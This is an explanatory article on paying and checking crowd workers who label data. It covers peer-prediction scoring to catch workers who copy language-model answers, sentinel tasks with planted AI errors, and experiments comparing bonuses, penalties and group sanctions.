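Workers' use of language models may also depend on who checks the work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that workers used ChatGPT less when a human assessed them. If that finding holds, requesters who save money by grading answers with AI may receive more AI-written answers.

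### Scoring what the model doesn't already predict

These methods help little when the answer is a single click, which contains no writing style to analyse. Half the assisted submissions in the shared histories involved choices, ratings or other short answers, but Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting peer prediction to check such labels.

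The requester needs several workers' labels for each item and a language model's labels for at least some of the items. The method then works like this:

1. Sort the items into groups according to the model's label.
2. Within each group, score workers by Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, which subtracts agreement on different items from agreement on the same item.
3. Average the scores, weighting each group by its size.

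For questions with more than two answers, the program first learns what counts as a match. Two answers x and y match within a group if

P(x and y on the same item) > P(x) × P(y)

On a five-point scale, for example, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might match.

Suppose half the comments are abusive, and the workers and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Among the comments that the model calls abusive, two honest workers agree 68% of the time when they label the same comment and 56% of the time when they label different ones, so they score the difference, 0.12. Two workers who copy the model always say "abusive", so they agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero.

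| What the two workers do | Ordinary multi-task rule | Rule that allows for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both read | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |
| One reads, the other copies | 0.18 | 0 |

The strongest guarantee holds only if a cheat's AI label adds no information about the truth or about other cheats' labels beyond what the requester's own model's label provides. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that this condition generally fails, even when the requester and the cheat use the same model, because the model's answers vary between runs.

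A weaker assumption is that two human answers share more information, beyond what the requester's AI label contains, than a cheat's answer shares with a human's or another cheat's. This held up better, and was generally true when the requester used the same model as the cheat. It is enough to make honesty the best choice for workers who would otherwise copy the model or answer at random on some items. It doesn't cover a worker who reads an item, forms an opinion and then blends it with the AI's answer.

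Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method finds cheats using existing labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Random guessing would give 0.50.

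| Labels | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Ordinary multi-task rule | Rule that allows for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred reply | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new rule hardly improves on the ordinary one for abusive comments but is much better for preference labels. It is also more dependable. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the ordinary rule scored 0.43 or less on preference labels, so it mistook good workers for cheats more often than not. The new rule's figure was 0.77. Labelling half the items with the model was usually enough for the new rule to beat the ordinary one. When a crowd contained no AI users, older methods such as Dawid and Skene's often did better.

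In these tests, the requester knew which model the cheats were using, but with real workers it would have to guess. Suppose the cheats in the example all copy the same model, but not the one the requester guessed. This model is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the guessed model's. Two of the cheats would then score 0.44, nearly four times as much as two honest workers. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gap should be smaller, but a requester that guesses the wrong model could still reward the cheats.

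The honest workers' score also falls as the model becomes more accurate, because their answers add less to the model's. Two honest workers score 0.12 when the model is right 80% of the time and 0.03 when it is right 95% of the time.

### Why effort costs more when the AI is better

The same difficulty arises when the requester openly gives workers an AI assistant. On many labelling platforms, the AI suggests a label and the worker approves or corrects it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

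Let r be the share of suggestions that are wrong and q the chance that a careful worker notices a wrong one. A worker who approves everything is right with probability 1 − r. A careful worker also corrects a share q of the mistakes, so

p − g = r × q

Suppose q is 0.8, taking care costs the worker 4 cents an answer, and the requester checks one answer in ten and pays a bonus if that answer is right.

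| Wrong suggestions | Bonus needed for each correct checked answer | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $0.49 |
| 1% | $50 | $4.99 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $49.99 |

Most of this money pays for the AI's accuracy. In the first row, a worker who approved everything without reading it would still collect 45 of the 49 cents.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond this simple bonus. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1/r as the error rate r falls. More complicated rules might do better, but if workers care only about average pay, any rule based on accuracy alone requires the average payment to grow at least as fast as log(1/r). When errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, 1/r grows a hundredfold and log(1/r) threefold. The result covers randomly chosen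 gold questions and payments for agreement with other workers. It assumes that payments can't be negative and leaves out what a worker would lose by being banned.

### Planting mistakes for workers to find

Yin and colleagues suggest paying workers for catching mistakes that the requester has planted. The system chooses a small share ρ of the tasks at random and shows a wrong suggestion on purpose. The requester knows the right answer to these "sentinel" tasks and pays a bonus b to workers who give it. Careful work then pays if

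ρ × b × q > c

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's natural error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of just over $1 is enough, and a careful worker earns an average of about 4 cents an answer in bonuses, whether the AI is wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand. Someone who approves everything earns no bonus.

The requester can make sentinels by altering correct suggestions or by reusing AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered suggestions are easy to produce but may look unnatural. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but the supply is limited, and workers may learn to recognise them, as with any small set of gold questions.

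On yes-or-no questions, a worker can earn the bonus by reversing every suggestion without reading, which gets every sentinel right and almost everything else wrong. The model of Yin and colleagues excludes this strategy because its workers only accept suggestions or correct real mistakes. A requester could prevent it by also checking some tasks with correct suggestions and withholding the bonus from workers who change them.

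Workers who use their own chatbot are harder to deal with. If the requester's AI deliberately labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the worker's chatbot will detect the error, and the worker can collect the bonus without looking at the picture. The requester could instead choose items that AI systems actually get wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this makes the items less representative. Sentinels also need a right answer, so they can't check whether a worker has given an honest opinion about two equally good replies.

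### Which items to send to workers

Requesters who can't afford to have everything labelled often send workers the items on which the AI is least certain. The usual methods for choosing these items assume that workers label them all with equal care. Yin and colleagues drop this assumption and choose the items, the bonus and the share of sentinels together within one budget.

They use the labels to estimate an average, such as the share of voters who approve of a politician's message. The estimate starts with the AI's prediction for every item, then adds the corrections that workers make. Each correction also has to stand for mistakes that nobody found. If the requester sends one item in ten to workers, uses 5% of those as sentinels and expects workers to catch 80% of mistakes, each correction counts as

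1 / (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.8) = 13

corrections. To make the estimate as precise as possible, the chance of sending an item to a worker should be proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it. An item with an expected squared error of 0.16 should therefore go to workers four times as often as one with 0.01.

More sentinels make workers more careful but leave less money for new labels. In a simplified version of the model, full effort costs the worker half a unit and each task pays a fixed 1 unit. The best share of tasks to use as sentinels is then 31% with a bonus of 2 units and 9% with a bonus of 10.

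Yin and colleagues tested the method on data from a survey after the 2020 US election and on protein measurements. To reach the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. But the researchers simulated the workers, using the same simple formulas for effort and cost that they had used to design the payments. With real workers, the requester would have to estimate what share of mistakes the workers catch, perhaps from their results on the sentinels. If workers catch 40% when the requester expects 80%, the estimate will include only half the correction it needs.

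## Rewards and punishments compared

In the effort condition, a $1 bonus and a $1 penalty create the same stake. But many people dislike losing a dollar more than they like gaining one, which economists call loss aversion. A penalty might therefore make workers more careful than a bonus of the same size would, or annoy them so much that they leave. Few experiments have tried rewards and punishments on the same task.

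*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers did better than chance, though their accuracy depended heavily on how hard the task was. They were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers to the same questions. A plain accuracy bonus of only 3 cents had little effect.

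Predicting other people's answers may help because a worker has to look at an item carefully before guessing how others will judge it. If so, a requester could get some of the benefit just by asking for the prediction. But a worker who predicts that others will pick the longer chatbot reply may then pick it too.

How the requester describes such a bonus also matters. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) tested several incentives on workers who labelled emotions. When the emotions were easy to label, no incentive did significantly better than the others. On harder items, workers gave more correct labels under a peer-prediction rule called Peer Truth Serum, but only if the instructions asked for answers that were "agreeing and novel". Saying that the same kind of bonus rewarded "surprisingly common" answers didn't help. A difference between a bonus and a penalty can therefore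 come partly from how the requester explains them.

### A three-cent bonus against a three-cent penalty

In a more direct test from 2011, Mechanical Turk workers screened 48 résumés for three management jobs, marking each as relevant or not. The right answers were the ratings of an experienced hiring director, who considered 17 of the résumés relevant. Each payment scheme began with 100 workers, and the analysis left out the roughly 13% whose answers to extra questions suggested they hadn't read the job descriptions.

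| Scheme | Pay if the worker matches the director | Pay if not | Relevant résumés found | Chosen résumés that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 6 cents | 6 cents | 33% | 47% |
| Bonus | 9 cents | 6 cents | 67% | 82% |
| Penalty | 6 cents | 3 cents | 54% | 68% |
| Both | 12 cents | 6 cents, or 3 if most answers were wrong | 78% | 82% |

The bonus and the penalty each put 3 cents a résumé at stake, and both worked better than flat pay. The bonus worked better than the penalty, but it also let workers earn more in total. Ho and colleagues found that an unconditional dollar can improve work too, so the higher pay may explain part of the difference. The combined scheme did best, but its stake was at least twice as large as the others.

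These figures imply that workers were right about 63% of the time with flat pay, 75% with the penalty and 83% with the bonus. Rejecting every résumé would have been right 65% of the time, so the flat-pay workers contributed almost nothing. At those accuracies, workers would earn about 5.2 cents a résumé with the penalty and 8.5 cents with the bonus under the announced rules. The penalty would therefore have given the requester more accurate answers than flat pay for less money.

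The researcher threatened to deduct pay but never did. The experiment therefore shows how workers respond to a threat, but not how they behave after losing money or whether they would come back for another job.

Workers reacted differently to the penalty in a companion task, where they rated résumés from 1 to 5. Their ratings bunched around the middle of the scale, while workers offered a bonus gave higher ratings. If workers who fear a penalty rate everyone a 3, the requester can't tell which candidates are outstanding.

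### Punishing the whole group

Penalties can also fall on people who made no mistake. *Overcoming free-riding in information goods* describes a laboratory game about free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing anything oneself. The researchers used the game to test rewards and sanctions for individuals and for groups. In a later experiment, they tried these interventions on people tagging images together.

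Rewarding individuals and punishing them had similar effects on average, and both significantly increased effort. The researchers had not predicted that punishment would motivate the people who received it. Group interventions worked better on average than individual ones, and punishing the group also produced a significant improvement.

This is evidence against the idea that a penalty motivates individuals much more than a reward does. However, the main result concerns effort, and people who tag more pictures don't necessarily choose better tags. Players of the ESP Game, for example, worked hard but entered generic tags such as "dog".

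The advantage of group incentives is surprising under the effort condition. Suppose five workers label one comment each and the requester checks one of the five labels at random. If that label is wrong, only the worker who gave it pays a fine under individual penalties, while all five pay under group penalties. A worker who takes care lowers her risk of a fine by 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, under either rule. If she cares only about her own money, she has no more reason to be careful under the group penalty, although the requester collects five times as many fines. People in a group may have worked harder because they didn't want to let the others down or face their disapproval.

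Group punishment is hard to defend to the people who did nothing wrong. If four of the five workers are careful and right 90% of the time, and the fifth guesses, individual penalties fine each careful worker 2% of the time and the guesser 10% of the time. Group penalties fine everyone 18% of the time. The careful workers are fined nine times as often, mostly because of a coworker they didn't choose and can't dismiss.

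A troll with nothing at stake could also exploit group penalties by failing checks on purpose, which would cost four other people their money. Workers on a large marketplace who never meet may feel little loyalty to a group that exists only in the requester's records. A group reward avoids the worst of the unfairness, because a careless member can cost the others a bonus but can't take money they have already earned.

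### Preference labels

No published experiment appears to have compared bonuses with penalties for preference labels. In their experiment with golden questions, Liu and colleagues penalized no group and offered every worker the same bonus, so the results can't show how much the bonus itself helped.

Much of the other research on noisy preference labels deals with the noise after workers have submitted their labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues mention filtering out suspicious labels and using training methods that are less sensitive to errors. A proper comparison of payments would still be feasible. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* used 68,000 annotations to compare 34 ways of improving crowd work, including worker screening and financial incentives, on subjective tasks of varying difficulty.

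The results for résumés and images may not carry over to human feedback. When careful workers match an expert only 63% of the time, as in the earlier example, the stake has to be about $3.08. If the requester checks one label in ten and applies the stake as a penalty, careful workers lose 11 cents a label on average and guessers lose 15. Workers would reasonably see a fine as bad luck, or as punishment for having a different opinion.

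### What each one costs

Where careful workers are right more often, a penalty can be much cheaper than a bonus. In the first section's example, with one answer in ten checked and careful workers right 90% of the time, the stake has to be about $1. A careful worker then receives or pays, on average,

bonus: 0.1 × 0.9 × $1 = 9 cents a label

penalty: 0.1 × 0.1 × $1 = 1 cent a label

With the bonus, the requester pays 9 cents a label even if the base pay is zero. With the penalty, base pay of 5 cents covers 4 cents of effort and 1 cent of expected fines. The requester gets that 1 cent back on average, so each label costs a net 4 cents.

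The 5-cent saving assumes that people will work for no more than the value of their effort. If they can earn more elsewhere, the requester has to match it under either scheme:

| Average pay needed to attract careful workers | Cost with a bonus | Cost with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents a label | 9 cents | 4 cents |
| 6 cents a label | 9 cents | 6 cents |
| 9 cents a label | 9 cents | 9 cents |
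| 12 cents a label | 12 cents | 12 cents |

A penalty costs less than a bonus only when the bonus would pay workers more than they need to take the job. A requester who already pays 12 cents can make 9 of those cents a bonus without spending more. Requesters who pay very little save the most with penalties, but their workers have the least money to pay a fine.

### Workers with little to lose

On a crowdsourcing marketplace, a fine is usually unpaid wages. Bohren and Kravitz's analysis of how a firm should pay crowd workers assumes that the firm can withhold wages but can't charge anyone for poor work. At 5 cents a label, a $1 penalty equals the pay for 20 labels. A worker who can lose only the pay for the failed label risks 5 cents, a twentieth of what the example requires.

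One solution is to combine many tasks into one job. The firm has a second worker repeat a few of the tasks, and the first worker's pay for the whole job depends on those few. Each check then affects more pay, without the firm having to check more tasks.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a job has 20 labels, the requester knows the right answers to two of them, and the worker gets paid only if both are right. A careful worker passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and a guesser 25%. Being careful throughout costs 80 cents, so it pays if

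pay × (0.81 − 0.25) > 80 cents

The pay has to be just over $1.43. Careful workers receive it for 81% of their jobs, so each label costs the requester about 6 cents, compared with 9 cents under separate bonuses. But careful workers get nothing for the other 19%, the same kind of risk as with double or nothing.

Requesters can also deduct fines from wages that workers have earned but not yet received. But a worker can escape much of a fine by abandoning her account. If she has 20 cents of unpaid wages and a new account costs 30 cents, she loses at most 50 cents from a $1 fine. Withholding every worker's first dollar would help, but newcomers would have to complete 20 labels before receiving any money and trust a stranger to pay them eventually.

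Some workers will have good reason to doubt that the requester will judge their answers fairly. If they expect the requester to fail one right answer in five, by mistake or to save money, they will see their chance of passing fall from 90% to 72% for careful work and from 50% to 40% for guessing. The stake then has to rise from $1 to $1.25, and a careful worker expects to lose 3.5 cents a label in fines instead of 1 cent, so base pay has to rise from 5 cents to 7.5. Distrust weakens a bonus too, but a worker who doesn't expect to get the bonus can still count on the base pay.

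### What happens to requesters who refuse to pay

Requesters on Mechanical Turk could keep work and refuse to pay for it, and workers had no formal appeal. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) measured how much a requester's reputation matters there. They set up 36 requester accounts and arranged for each to have 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ones or none on Turkopticon, a site where workers rate requesters. The well-rated accounts recruited workers about 50% faster than the unrated ones and twice as fast as the badly rated ones, without getting worse work.

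Benson and colleagues calculate, from an earlier estimate of how workers respond to pay, that a badly rated requester would have to offer almost 200% more than a well-rated one to recruit as quickly, and an unrated requester 100% more. If penalties gave the requester in the example a bad rating, base pay might have to rise from 5 cents to nearly 15, so a label would cost about 14 cents after fines, compared with 9 cents with the bonus. This is a rough upper figure, because ratings also reflect other things, such as how long jobs take, and a requester who explains the fines and applies them fairly might keep a good rating.

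Workers had good reason to consult Turkopticon's ratings. In a second experiment by Benson and colleagues, a research assistant did jobs for different requesters without knowing their ratings. Well-rated and badly rated requesters advertised similar pay, but the well-rated ones paid 40% more per hour because their jobs took less time and they rejected less work. When the site's servers failed, badly rated requesters recruited about as fast as before, which suggests that they relied on workers who never looked at the site. Requesters who avoid rejecting bad work for fear of reviews are therefore protecting a valuable reputation.

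Lower pay also drives people away from a job they have already started. In *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler raised some Mechanical Turk workers' pay and cut others' by the same amount. The cuts had a larger effect than the raises on how much work people did, mainly because people quit, but the quality of the work didn't change. This fits the idea that a loss affects whether people stay more than an equal gain does. However, a general pay cut differs from a fine for a mistake, which workers may accept if they think they deserve it.

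The effect of workers leaving depends on which ones leave. In the example, an accurate check costs guessers 5 cents a label and careful workers 1 cent, so a penalty should drive guessers away first. If the gold answers are unreliable, careful workers pay almost as much as guessers, and those with other job offers will probably leave first. Wrongly closing accounts does similar damage, but a closed account is harder for a worker to recover from than a $1 fine.

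Appeals limit this damage but take staff time. Published figures on their cost are hard to find, so any estimate depends on assumptions. In the example, careful workers fail a check on one label in a hundred. If they appeal every time and a staff member earning $20 an hour needs three minutes to review each case, appeals add 1 cent a label, and the penalty can still be cheaper than the bonus. If an expert earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes for each case, appeals add 10 cents a label, twice what the penalty could save.
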